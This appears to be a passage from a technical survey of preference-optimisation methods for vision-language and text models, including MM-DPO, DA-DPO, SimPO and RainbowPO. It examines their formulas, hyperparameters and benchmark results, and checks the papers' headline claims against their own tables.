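The reward model in MM-RLHF, built on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, first generates a critique of the answer. A second output layer then computes a score from the question, the answer and the critique, whereas an ordinary reward model uses only the question and the answer.

The annotators' comments were accurate but too short to be good training targets, so GPT-4o expanded them, with instructions not to add new judgements. The reward model learns to reproduce the expanded comments token by token. It is trained to score answers with the Bradley–Terry loss, $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the chosen and the rejected answer. The scoring layer reads the expanded human comments during training, but afterwards it reads critiques that the model writes itself.

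The team built a test set of 170 pairs from ten queries in each of five categories. The table shows the share of pairs on which each judge agreed with the annotators, and the share of queries for which it agreed with them on every pair.

| Judge | Pairs correct | Queries with all pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 50% |
| Reward model trained without critiques | 75% | 50% |
| Reward model trained on the original short comments | 79% | 57% |
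| Full reward model | 85% | 67% |
| Full reward model, given human critiques at test time | 93% | 87% |

Critiques therefore help, and better ones would help more, but the sample is small. The 85% accuracy would have a margin of error of about five points if the 170 pairs were independent, and the margin is probably wider because several pairs come from the same query. Accuracy also varies by category, from 100% on long-answer questions to 71% on short-answer questions and 66% on safety. Short-answer questions are the largest category in the data set, so the signal is weak for many of the pairs it is meant to weight.

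On a second benchmark, which covers general questions, hallucination and reasoning, the reward model averaged 50.2%, better than any open model in the comparison but well below GPT-4o's 62.4%. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe their model as comparable to or better than GPT-4o on both benchmarks.

### From the margin to a value of β

The reward margin $\delta=r_w-r_l$ is the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers. It is unrelated to the anchor value in mDPO, which has the same symbol. Because the scores come from a Bradley–Terry loss, $\sigma(\delta)$ is the model's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer is better. MM-DPO turns the margin into a temperature:

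$$\beta(\delta)=\beta_{\text{ori}}\Big(1+w\big(1-e^{-k\delta}\big)\Big)$$

Here $\beta_{\text{ori}}$ is the base value, which the team set to 0.1. The expression $1-e^{-k\delta}$ is zero when the two scores are equal and approaches one as the margin grows. The number $w$ sets the largest possible increase, so β stays between $\beta_{\text{ori}}$ and $(1+w)\beta_{\text{ori}}$. The number $k$ sets how quickly β approaches the upper limit.

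With the default values $w=0.5$ and $k=0.5$, a pair with a margin of 2 gets

$$\beta(2)=0.1\times\big(1+0.5\times(1-e^{-1})\big)\approx0.132$$

The next table keeps $w=0.5$ and varies $k$. The values 0.1 and 2 only serve as illustrations.

| Margin $\delta$ | Estimated probability that the chosen answer is better | β with $k=0.1$ | β with $k=0.5$ | β with $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
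| 0.5 | 62% | 0.102 | 0.111 | 0.132 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.105 | 0.120 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.109 | 0.132 | 0.149 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.116 | 0.143 | 0.150 |

A small $k$ keeps β close to its base value for most pairs. If $k$ is large, even a moderate reward margin raises β almost to its maximum, so the method does little more than separate pairs with small margins from the rest. The right $k$ also depends on the scale of the reward scores, so a different reward model might need a different value.

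With the default settings, β varies by at most a factor of 1.5 between pairs, whereas the linear rule in β-DPO can in principle give any value. Zhang and colleagues set the bound to prevent overly aggressive updates. They treat a higher β as a stronger update, but this holds only until the policy has separated the two answers by a certain amount.

Negative margins, which occur when the reward model scores the rejected answer above the one chosen by human ranking, need separate treatment. This happened for about 15% of the test pairs. For these pairs, $1-e^{-k\delta}$ is negative and has no lower limit. With the default settings, β is zero at a margin of about −2.2 and negative below that.

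Zhang and colleagues state that they keep β between $\beta_{\text{ori}}$ and $(1+w)\beta_{\text{ori}}$, so the code presumably raises any lower value to 0.1. A pair whose label the reward model contradicts would then have the same loss as in standard DPO at $\beta=0.1$. MM-DPO can raise β for confident pairs but cannot lower it below the base value for suspect ones.

This may happen less often in training than in the test. The reward model was trained on the same data set that supplies MM-DPO's pairs, so its scores probably agree with the annotators more often, and by larger margins, on those pairs.

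A survey by Yu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on MM-RLHF, gives a different loss, in which the margin multiplies β directly, so the temperature is $\beta(r_w-r_l)$. A margin of 2 would then give 0.2 instead of 0.132, and a margin of 0.5 would give 0.05 instead of 0.111. A pair with equal scores would contribute nothing to training, and a negative margin would reverse the direction of training. The survey's formula may be shorthand, but code based on it would implement a different method, without the bound that Zhang and colleagues consider essential.

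### Results before and after training

Zhang and colleagues trained three VLMs on the full data set: the 7-billion-parameter and 0.5-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-OneVision, and a 1-billion-parameter InternVL2 model. The next table compares each model before and after training. OCRBench tests how well a model reads text in images, while MME-RealWorld and RealWorldQA use high-resolution or real-world scenes. Lower is better for the two hallucination rates.

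| Benchmark | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | InternVL2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Wild, overall | 90.7 → 97.9 | 74.6 → 79.2 | 73.8 → 75.8 |
| WildVision, win rate | 15.2 → 37.2 | 12.6 → 14.6 | 41.8 → 49.0 |
| MathVista, chain-of-thought prompt | 59.1 → 61.6 | 32.3 → 32.7 | 49.6 → 49.9 |
| OCRBench | 62.3 → 69.3 | 57.7 → 60.2 | 75.2 → 77.1 |
| MMHal-Bench, score | 3.22 → 4.08 | 3.33 → 3.42 | 3.02 → 3.10 |
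| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate | 38.5 → 38.5 | 49.0 → 46.3 | 55.2 → 55.4 |
| Object HalBench, rate per answer | 44.0 → 41.7 | 42.7 → 42.3 | 38.7 → 37.0 |
| MME-RealWorld, English | 48.4 → 47.0 | 34.6 → 34.4 | 33.6 → 36.6 |
| MME-RealWorld, Chinese | 54.0 → 53.4 | 32.1 → 31.1 | 44.1 → 43.1 |
| RealWorldQA | 66.4 → 65.8 | 55.4 → 55.2 | 51.5 → 54.9 |

The largest model gained the most, especially in conversation. Its score on MMHal-Bench, a hallucination benchmark, rose by 0.86, but the share of its answers with a hallucination stayed at 38.5%, so the higher score can't be due to fewer such answers. On MathVista, the model gained 2.5 points with a chain-of-thought prompt but lost 0.3 with another prompt format. For the two smaller models, most scores outside conversation and safety changed by no more than a point or two.

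Both LLaVA-OneVision models dropped 0.2 to 1.4 points on all three high-resolution or real-world tests. InternVL2 gained about three points on two of them and lost one point on the third. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results to the small number of very high-resolution images in their data.

InternVL2-1B's starting WildVision win rate of 41.8% looks odd. It is far above the 15.2% of the much larger LLaVA-OneVision-7B, although InternVL2-1B is well behind that model on LLaVA-Wild.

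GPT-4o graded the conversation benchmarks and also wrote some of the answers in the training data. If GPT-4o gives higher scores to answers in its own style, some of the gain in conversation could come from the trained model imitating that style.

### Two sets of headline figures

*MM-RLHF* claims in its abstract a 19.5% increase in conversational ability and a 60% improvement in safety for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Its introduction instead gives an average gain of 11% in conversation and a 57% reduction in unsafe behaviour. Readers can roughly check these figures against the paper's tables.

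For the 7B model, the average of the seven conversation scores rises by 13.6% from its starting value. The average of just the overall LLaVA-Wild score, the LLaVA-Wilder score and the two WildVision scores rises by 19.4%, close to the figure in the abstract. About half of that increase comes from the WildVision win rate. Across all seven scores, the 0.5B model improves by 4.5% and InternVL2 by 5.7%, so the gain of more than 10% that Zhang and colleagues report for conversation depends on the largest model.

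The average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40.2% to 13.9% for the 7B model, a relative reduction of 65%, and by 28% for the 0.5B model. For InternVL2, the printed averages give a reduction of 17%. However, the printed average after training is 38.9%, while the six individual rates average 32.1%, which would give a reduction of 31%. With either figure, the claim that unsafe behaviour fell by at least half holds only for the 7B model, the largest of the three.

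The safety benchmark also shares a source with the training data. VLGuard, an existing collection of harmful images and requests, supplied much of the safety training data and two of the six tests in the average. Those two tests account for about two-thirds of the 7B model's improvement. The model became worse on some other tests. It described the content of targeted adversarial images 40% of the time, up from 37%, and its score for recognising risks fell from 82% to 76%.

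The lower figures may come from standard DPO on the new data, and the higher ones from MM-DPO. Right after giving the 11% and 57% in the introduction, Zhang and colleagues write that the reward model amplifies the gains. But they do not say that the two sets of figures come from different methods, and their main tables have no column for standard DPO. Neither set appears in the abstract of the version published at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference.

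The before-and-after figures combine the effects of new human preference data, dynamic weighting, and an SFT loss that the team added to stabilise training. The team searched over five learning rates and five weights for the SFT loss, from 0 to 1, and InternVL2 did better without the SFT loss. The trained models benefited from this search, although the team presents the gains in conversation and safety as needing no hyperparameter tuning.

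### How much the weighting adds to DPO

An appendix compares MM-DPO with standard DPO on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, using a random fifth of the data, about 24,000 pairs, to reduce the training required. Standard DPO on these pairs improved the model across a range of benchmarks, especially in conversation and reading text. Zhang and colleagues report a further steady improvement with MM-DPO, but they show it only in a chart, without giving numbers in the text. Their account makes clear that the data set itself helps, but not how much the weighting adds.

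The comparison also lacks an important control, a run of DPO with β fixed at MM-DPO's average. MM-DPO can only raise β above 0.1, so its average is higher than that, perhaps 0.13 if margins around 2 are typical. Without this control, even a clear gain over DPO at 0.1 could come from the higher β rather than from setting β separately for each pair.

The team also varied $w$ and $k$. Most combinations improved the average score, but they warn against making both values large or both small. Under the formula, β hardly moves from its base value when both are small, and nearly every pair gets the same high β when both are large.

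The only alternative method in the appendix adjusts β with the implicit reward, as β-DPO does. It did not work, and Zhang and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the human rankings contain little noise, so there is little need to reduce β for bad pairs, and a VLM's implicit reward may be too unreliable to guide the adjustment.

The comparison was not quite fair to β-DPO. According to the appendix, the β-DPO baseline adjusted β for each sample, whereas Wu and colleagues recommend adjusting it for each batch. Besides using a different source for the margin, the baseline could lower β below its base value, which MM-DPO never does. If the data are as clean as the team believes, lowering β might by itself explain why the baseline did worse. Testing an implicit margin in MM-DPO's bounded formula would have separated this effect from that of the margin's source.

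Zhang and colleagues present their result as evidence against the common view that per-pair adjustment is unstable. Wu and colleagues' per-pair rule failed even with external reward models, but it was linear and had no stated bound, so the bound in MM-DPO may matter as much as the quality of the reward model.

A separate experiment shows the limits of replacing human rankings with a reward model. The team had LLaVA-OneVision-7B generate up to eight answers per query and ranked them with different reward models, including their own. Better reward models gave slightly better results, but training on these pairs still worked far worse than training on human-ranked answers from larger models. On difficult multiple-choice questions, all eight answers were sometimes wrong, so even a perfect ranking could not have provided a good chosen answer.

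### Large margins and overfitting

MM-DPO assumes that a pair with a large margin should have more influence throughout training. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar assumption in *Uni-DPO* and found a problem with it. They multiply each pair's loss by a quality weight, $\sigma(\eta\delta)$, where $\delta$ is again an external score margin and $\eta$ is a scaling constant. This scales the gradient directly and leaves β unchanged.

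With the quality weight alone, the loss on held-out data fell and then rose again, a sign of overfitting. Peng and colleagues think this happens because the model has already learnt many of the high-quality pairs and gains little from more emphasis on them. They therefore added a second weight that shrinks as the implicit reward margin grows, and the held-out loss then fell steadily. Their full method also adds a likelihood term for difficult, high-quality chosen answers. They report gains over other methods on both multimodal and text benchmarks.

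They also compared the two kinds of margin on a set of preference pairs, with mathematical problems as examples, and found a correlation of only about 0.08 between the external score margin and the implicit reward margin. If that also holds for VLM data, MM-DPO and a per-pair version of β-DPO would give their highest β values to largely different pairs, even though both raise β as their margin grows. The overfitting result does not transfer directly to MM-DPO, which changes β within a narrow range and leaves the loss unweighted. But the only part of MM-DPO that responds to what the policy has already learnt is the shrinking gradient weight it inherits from DPO.

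### Weighting by difficulty

Other methods for VLMs weight pairs by difficulty. The survey by Yu and colleagues includes DAMA, which scales β according to the difficulty of the data and the model's current responses. *DA-DPO* compares difficulty weighting with uniform weighting in more detail, including several values of β for the DPO baseline.

DA-DPO estimates difficulty without a purpose-built reward model. CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, scores both answers against the image. A VLM, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, supplies the log-probability of each answer. For each measure, the method subtracts the rejected answer's value from the chosen answer's and converts the gap to a number between 0 and 1 for where the pair stands in the data set. It then averages the two numbers, giving more weight to the measure that agrees more often with the preference labels, and multiplies β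 by one plus this average, a factor between 1 and 2.

The paper estimates that this takes about 41 hours on one A100 graphics card for 180,000 pairs, compared with about 282 hours to train a reward model and run it.

*DA-DPO* also raises β as the gap grows, but its stated purpose is the opposite of MM-DPO's. MM-DPO does this to give clear pairs more influence, while *DA-DPO* treats clear pairs as too easy and tries to keep the policy from drifting too far on them. Either description can fit, depending on how far training has already separated the answers.

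In the main comparison for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the factor raises DA-DPO's base β of 0.2 to about 0.3 on average, while DPO uses 0.1. An appendix includes DPO runs at higher β, which allow a closer comparison. In the next table, the AMBER and Object HalBench columns give the percentage of image descriptions that contain hallucinations, and GQA and SEED-Bench test general visual understanding.

| Model | β | AMBER ↓ | Object HalBench ↓ | GQA ↑ | SEED-Bench ↑ |
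|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 36.4 | 54.7 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 35.7 | 43.3 | 45.3 | 57.7 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 30.0 | 44.2 | 58.5 | 47.9 |
| DPO | 0.3 | 29.4 | 45.3 | 56.8 | 54.7 |
| DA-DPO | 0.2 to 0.4 | 28.0 | 39.7 | 59.8 | 64.8 |

On AMBER, DA-DPO leads DPO by 7.7 points when DPO uses $\beta=0.1$, but by only 1.4 when DPO uses $\beta=0.3$ and the average β is similar. The lead on GQA shrinks from 14.5 points to 3.0. On Object HalBench, however, it grows from 3.6 to 5.6, and on SEED-Bench it remains around ten points at $\beta=0.3$. Difficulty weighting therefore seems to add something that a higher fixed β does not, though on some benchmarks it adds less than it appears to in the main comparison.

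These results warrant caution because the DPO model at $\beta=0.1$ uses weights published by an earlier project, so its training may have differed in other ways. DPO's SEED-Bench score also drops by almost ten points between $\beta=0.1$ and 0.2 and then partly recovers, which suggests that individual runs are unstable.

Where DA-DPO scores higher than DPO, it often still scores lower than the original model. In the table above, both methods reduce hallucinations but score below the original model on GQA and SEED-Bench. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the LLaVA-Wild score falls from 80.0 to 72.9 with DPO and to 73.7 with DA-DPO. Zhang and colleagues saw the same base model improve on that benchmark after training on human-ranked answers. The absolute scores aren't directly comparable because the evaluation set-ups differ, but the opposite changes in score suggest that the choice of training data can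 matter more than the weighting rule.

*DA-DPO* also tests whether removing easy pairs is enough. DPO trained without the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of pairs had hallucination rates of 39.0%, 38.3% and 42.7% on Object HalBench. The lowest is close to DA-DPO's, which is reported as 37.7% in this comparison and 39.7% in the main one. But all three filtered models scored between 50 and 53 on SEED-Bench, below unfiltered DPO's 57.7. These results suggest that easy pairs do little to reduce hallucination in descriptions but help preserve general ability.

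Another experiment sorted the pairs into four groups by the size of the gap and trained a separate DPO model on each. When CLIP measured the gap, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose from 41.3% for the group with the smallest gaps to 52.7% for the group with the largest, which contradicts the idea that clear pairs teach the model most. When the gap was measured by LLaVA's log-probabilities, there was no such trend, and on AMBER the groups with larger gaps did slightly better than the group with the smallest. The value of a clear pair therefore depends on how the gap is measured. MM-DPO uses neither measure but a margin from a reward model trained on human data, and repeating the experiment with that margin would test MM-DPO's premise directly.

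## SimPO: length-normalised rewards and a fixed target margin

β-DPO and MM-DPO change the temperature but keep DPO's reward, which compares the policy with a reference model. SimPO, short for simple preference optimisation, replaces the reward itself. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model, score each answer by its average log-probability per token, and require the chosen answer to win by a fixed margin.

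### How DPO's reward can disagree with the model

DPO's implicit reward depends on how much more probable an answer has become since training began, not on how probable it is now. The loss can therefore fall while the rejected answer remains more probable than the chosen one.

Suppose the chosen and rejected answers are each 20 tokens long, and the reference model gives them average log-probabilities of −1.2 and −0.8 per token. After training, the averages are −1.1 and −0.9. The answers' log-ratios are now 2 and −2, so the gap $m$ is 4 and the implicit reward favours the chosen answer. But the log-probabilities of the full answers are −22 and −18, so the model is still about 55 times as likely to produce the rejected one.

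Meng and colleagues found that this is common. They trained a text model with DPO on UltraFeedback, a collection of varied prompts with rated answers. In almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly, the chosen answer had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one. They suspect that this hurts the output, because generation uses only the policy's own probabilities.

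Under DPO, however, such a pair is not a failure. DPO's optimal policy reweights the reference model, so a good answer that the reference model rarely gives can remain less likely than a mediocre one that it gives often. Models also usually generate text by sampling one token at a time, without ranking complete answers by their average log-probability. The average is therefore only a proxy for what the model will produce, and experiments are needed to show whether training on it helps.

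### The reward and the loss

SimPO's reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, which for a VLM would include the image, is

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Dividing by the number of tokens $|y|$ matters more in SimPO than it would in DPO. An answer's log-probability is a sum of negative numbers, so long answers tend to have lower totals than short ones. In DPO, the reference model's total offsets most of this difference. SimPO has no reference model, so without the division, the model would have to inflate the probability of a long chosen answer to give it a higher reward than a short rejected one.

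The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_w)-r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_l)-\gamma\big)$$

where $\gamma$ is the target margin. With $\Delta r$ for the difference between the two rewards, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(\gamma-\Delta r)\Big[\frac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

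In DPO, every pair starts with the same weight, $\beta/2$, but in SimPO the weights differ from the first step. A pair that the model ranks wrongly by a wide margin starts with a weight close to $\beta$, and one that it already ranks correctly by much more than $\gamma$ starts close to zero. The target margin $\gamma$ is soft. When $\Delta r$ equals $\gamma$, the loss is still 0.69 and the weight is $\beta/2$, so training keeps widening the margin.

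Length normalisation also changes how much each token counts. If the chosen answer is a 200-token chain of thought and the rejected answer gives only the result, in two tokens, each rejected token has 100 times the gradient weight of each chosen token. In DPO, all 202 tokens would have the same weight. Meng and colleagues see this equal weighting as a fault because it lets long answers dominate training, but SimPO could create the opposite imbalance on VLM data with many one-word answers.

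### Reading β and γ

SimPO's β usually lies between 2 and 10, compared with about 0.1 for DPO, but the two are on different scales because SimPO's β multiplies an average over tokens and DPO's multiplies a sum. DPO's β should therefore be compared with SimPO's $\beta/|y|$, which at $\beta=2$ is 0.1 for a 20-token answer and 0.01 for a 200-token one. SimPO also has no reference model, so its β does not control how strongly the trained model is kept close to one.

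The margin γ only has meaning relative to β, because the rewards differ by γ when the average log-probabilities differ by $\gamma/\beta$. The table gives the values that Meng and colleagues chose. The last column, calculated from them, gives the ratio of the chosen answer's geometric mean token probability to the rejected answer's when the rewards differ by exactly γ.

| Model | β | γ | γ/β | Ratio per token |
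|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B, Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, Instruct, with better preference labels | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.3 |

These ratios multiply across the tokens of an answer, so for two answers of 20 tokens, a $\gamma/\beta$ of 0.5 makes the whole chosen answer about 22,000 times as probable as the rejected one. The best $\gamma/\beta$ varies by a factor of almost seven between models, so each new model needs its own search. Meng and colleagues list this manual tuning among the method's limitations.

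### What the reference model provided

In the SimPO experiments with Llama-3-8B, dropping the reference model cut training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with an ordinary DPO implementation. Meng and colleagues note that DPO can use as little memory as SimPO if the software runs the reference model separately from training, although this is not standard practice.

One thing SimPO gives up is a margin suited to each pair. The input to the logistic function in DPO can be rearranged as

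$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The second term acts as DPO's target margin, but it varies from pair to pair, while SimPO's γ is the same for every pair. DPO's target is high when the reference model assigns a much higher probability to the chosen answer than to the rejected one, and negative when it assigns a higher probability to the rejected answer.

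SimPO also drops the part of the loss that keeps the model close to the starting model. Meng and colleagues rely instead on a small learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of language models. They measured the KL divergence from the starting model on chosen answers outside the training set and found that it stayed fairly small. They acknowledge that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its answers degenerate.

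### The 2024 results against DPO

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each in two versions. For the Base versions, they fine-tuned the pre-trained model themselves and used the existing UltraFeedback pairs. For the Instruct versions, they started from the developers' instruction-tuned models, sampled five answers per prompt, and used the reward model PairRM to pick the best and worst.

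The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical queries. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers on both benchmarks. The last column gives the average answer length on AlpacaEval 2. Each cell shows DPO's value first and SimPO's second.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Base | 15.1% → 21.5% | 10.4% → 16.6% | 1,477 → 1,868 |
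| Mistral-7B, Instruct | 26.8% → 32.1% | 16.3% → 21.0% | 1,808 → 2,193 |
| Llama-3-8B, Base | 18.2% → 22.0% | 15.9% → 23.4% | 1,585 → 1,795 |
| Llama-3-8B, Instruct | 40.3% → 44.7% | 32.6% → 33.8% | 1,883 → 1,825 |

SimPO led in all eight comparisons, by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard. The smallest lead was 1.2 points, on Arena-Hard with Llama-3-8B Instruct, where the two confidence intervals overlap. On MT-Bench, a smaller conversation test, the methods scored almost the same.

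Meng and colleagues tuned the DPO baseline carefully, searching over three values of β and four learning rates. For SimPO they searched the same learning rates but twelve combinations of β and γ, which gave them a better chance of finding a good setting for SimPO.

The SimPO paper says the method barely exploits answer length, citing a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 that is consistently higher than the raw one. But the paper's own results include an exception, Mistral-7B Instruct, which scored 32.1% with length control and 34.8% without. Three of the four SimPO models also wrote answers 13% to 26% longer than DPO's on that benchmark. SimPO's leads in length-controlled win rate are still real gains by that measure, but the Arena-Hard results were not corrected for length.

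In a later experiment, Meng and colleagues relabelled the Llama-3-8B Instruct pairs with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM. DPO's length-controlled score rose from 40.3% to 48.2%, and SimPO's from 44.7% to 53.7%. The better labels helped DPO more than switching to SimPO had with the original labels. With the new labels, the two methods tied at 47.5% in raw win rate, and SimPO's lead in the length-controlled score came from its shorter answers.

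With the same recipe, SimPO raised Gemma-2-9B's score from 51.1% to 72.4% and DPO raised it to 67.8%, but the two methods scored almost the same on Arena-Hard. In September 2024, the SimPO version ranked 25th on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, compared with 36th for the original model. This comparison doesn't show a gain over DPO.

These figures are now dated, since they describe text models of up to nine billion parameters from 2023 and 2024, as judged by a model of the same period. The evidence on which parts of the method produced the gain is still useful.

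### Removing length normalisation or the margin

Meng and colleagues removed each part of SimPO in turn on the two Mistral models and later added the same parts to DPO. The AlpacaEval 2 figures below are length-controlled.

| Method | Base: AlpacaEval 2 | Base: Arena-Hard | Instruct: AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 11.7% | 30.9% | 20.5% |
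| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 9.4% | 19.1% | 16.3% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 26.8% | 16.3% |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0% | 15.2% | 21.7% | 15.6% |
| DPO with a margin | 15.2% | 10.3% | 23.0% | 14.7% |

Length normalisation matters most in SimPO. Removing it lowered quality for both the Base and Instruct models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and SimPO fell below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 for both. Answers became repetitive, and they grew longer in three of the four cases. On AlpacaEval 2, average length rose from 1,868 to 2,345 for the Base model but fell from 2,193 to 2,067 for the Instruct model. On Arena-Hard, it rose from 699 to 851 for the Base model and from 539 to 679 for the Instruct model.

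Part of that damage may come from the scale of the reward. Without length normalisation, the same β multiplies a sum over perhaps hundreds of tokens, so a fair test would need a much smaller β.

The margin helped less. With γ set to zero, SimPO scored about five points lower on both benchmarks for the Base model but only about one point lower or less for the Instruct model, and it still beat DPO in every case. As γ increased, the reward ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate rose and then fell. A larger γ also lowered the average log-probability of the chosen answers, so SimPO still shows the likelihood displacement seen in DPO.

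On the Base model, adding length normalisation to DPO closed 5.9 points of its 6.4-point gap to SimPO on AlpacaEval 2. On the Instruct model, it made DPO five points worse. Meng and colleagues attribute this difference to the data, because answer length was strongly linked to preference in the Base pairs, while the chosen and rejected answers in the Instruct pairs had similar lengths. If this explanation is right, length normalisation might not help VLMs trained on pairs of similar length.

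### Separating the components

In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) examined more than ten DPO variants to find which of their parts improve on DPO. They trained Llama-3-8B Instruct on answers ranked by ArmoRM, added one part at a time, and tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. All the models in the next table were trained for three epochs.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
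|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.88% | 42.29% |
| DPO with a margin | 41.70% | 39.85% |
| DPO with length normalisation | 44.27% | 42.37% |
| – plus a margin | 42.77% | 41.38% |
| – plus an SFT loss | 39.90% | 38.66% |
| – plus a mixed reference | 47.45% | 45.89% |

Length normalisation helped here even though this was an Instruct model, and it reduced the average answer length from 2,169 to 1,942. Adding a margin did not help DPO, with or without length normalisation, which agrees with the Mistral results.

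Zhao and colleagues argue that the margin γ helps SimPO because it stands in for the missing reference model. If a reference policy preferred the chosen answer by the same amount per token in every pair, length-normalised DPO with that policy would have the same form as SimPO. On this reading, adding γ to DPO fails because DPO already gets a margin from its real reference model.

The mixed reference in the last row of the table is a compromise based on this idea. It sets each pair's margin to $\alpha$ times the margin implied by the real reference model, plus $(1-\alpha)\gamma$. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives SimPO, and $\alpha=1$ gives length-normalised DPO. Zhao and colleagues report that a value in between worked best. However, when they tuned SimPO further for their final comparison, it reached 48.40%, slightly above the mixed version's 47.45%, although SimPO's raw win rate was lower. It is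 therefore uncertain whether mixing improves on plain SimPO.

In their comparison of training lengths, SimPO led DPO by ten points in length-controlled win rate after one pass through the data (47.96% to 37.95%). After three passes, with both methods tuned further, it led by 4.8 points in length-controlled win rate and 0.6 in raw win rate. With Llama-3-70B as the judge instead of GPT-4 Turbo, SimPO led by 0.8 points with length control and trailed by 1.7 without it.

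Meng and colleagues trained every method for a single pass because that generally worked best in their preliminary tests. For this model and these labels, a single pass seems to have limited DPO's performance. The result comes from one model and one benchmark, but it shows that part of a gain over DPO can come from the training schedule.

### SimPO as maximum-entropy learning

The original paper motivated SimPO by its match with generation, without deriving it from an objective as Rafailov and colleagues had derived DPO. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, supply such a derivation. They replace the KL penalty in DPO's starting objective with a bonus for entropy:

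$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\beta\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is the average of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$, and it is high when the policy spreads its probability over many answers. The optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

This is DPO's solution without $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as if the reference model assigned every answer the same probability. The remaining steps are the same as for DPO. The predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred is then the logistic function of β times the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities.

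That is SimPO without length normalisation or γ. Çağatan and Akgün state that both are practical additions that do not follow from the derivation. The theory thus explains how a preference loss can work without a reference model, but it does not account for length normalisation, the part of SimPO that matters most for outperforming DPO.

### Instability without a reference

In the same work, Çağatan and Akgün tested whether an entropy bonus can replace the KL penalty in online reinforcement learning, where the model keeps generating new answers and a reward model scores them. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which suits training with a KL penalty, all three models overoptimised with the entropy bonus, meaning that their reward-model scores rose while the real quality of their summaries fell. The smallest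 and largest models were stable at $10^{-7}$, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model did no better than its SFT version, even at $5 \times 10^{-8}$.

They attribute the problem to the form of the bonus. A KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from the reference model, which pulls the policy back. An entropy bonus instead grows whenever the model's answers become less probable, so it can reward further drift. For the smallest model, setting the bonus to zero gave similar results in the stable runs, so the bonus did not keep training stable. Each setting had only one run, so the middle-sized model's odd behaviour could be partly chance.

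SimPO learns offline from a fixed set of pairs, so these failures do not carry over directly. Çağatan and Akgün test the offline case in an appendix, using SimPO on the 1-billion-parameter model. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which is effective for DPO, SimPO overoptimised at every γ tested, and larger margins made the overoptimisation worse. It performed well at $2\times10^{-7}$. They conclude that a low learning rate can act as an anchor in place of the reference model.

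Experiments on larger models support this, but they also show a trade-off. Users told Meng and colleagues that the team's Llama-3 SimPO models had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge, so the team retrained Llama-3-8B Instruct at lower learning rates. GSM measures school mathematics, and MMLU measures general knowledge.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
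| SimPO, learning rate $4\times10^{-7}$ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| SimPO, learning rate $5\times10^{-7}$ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| SimPO, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

The highest rate gave the best chat score but lowered the mathematics score by 21 points. Halving the rate preserved almost all of the model's other abilities, but the chat score then fell below the 48.2% that DPO had reached with ArmoRM labels. DPO was no safer in a separate evaluation of mathematics, where it lowered the same starting model's score by 14 points and SimPO lowered it by 13. Gemma-2-9B lost almost nothing with either method, so the risk also depends on the model.

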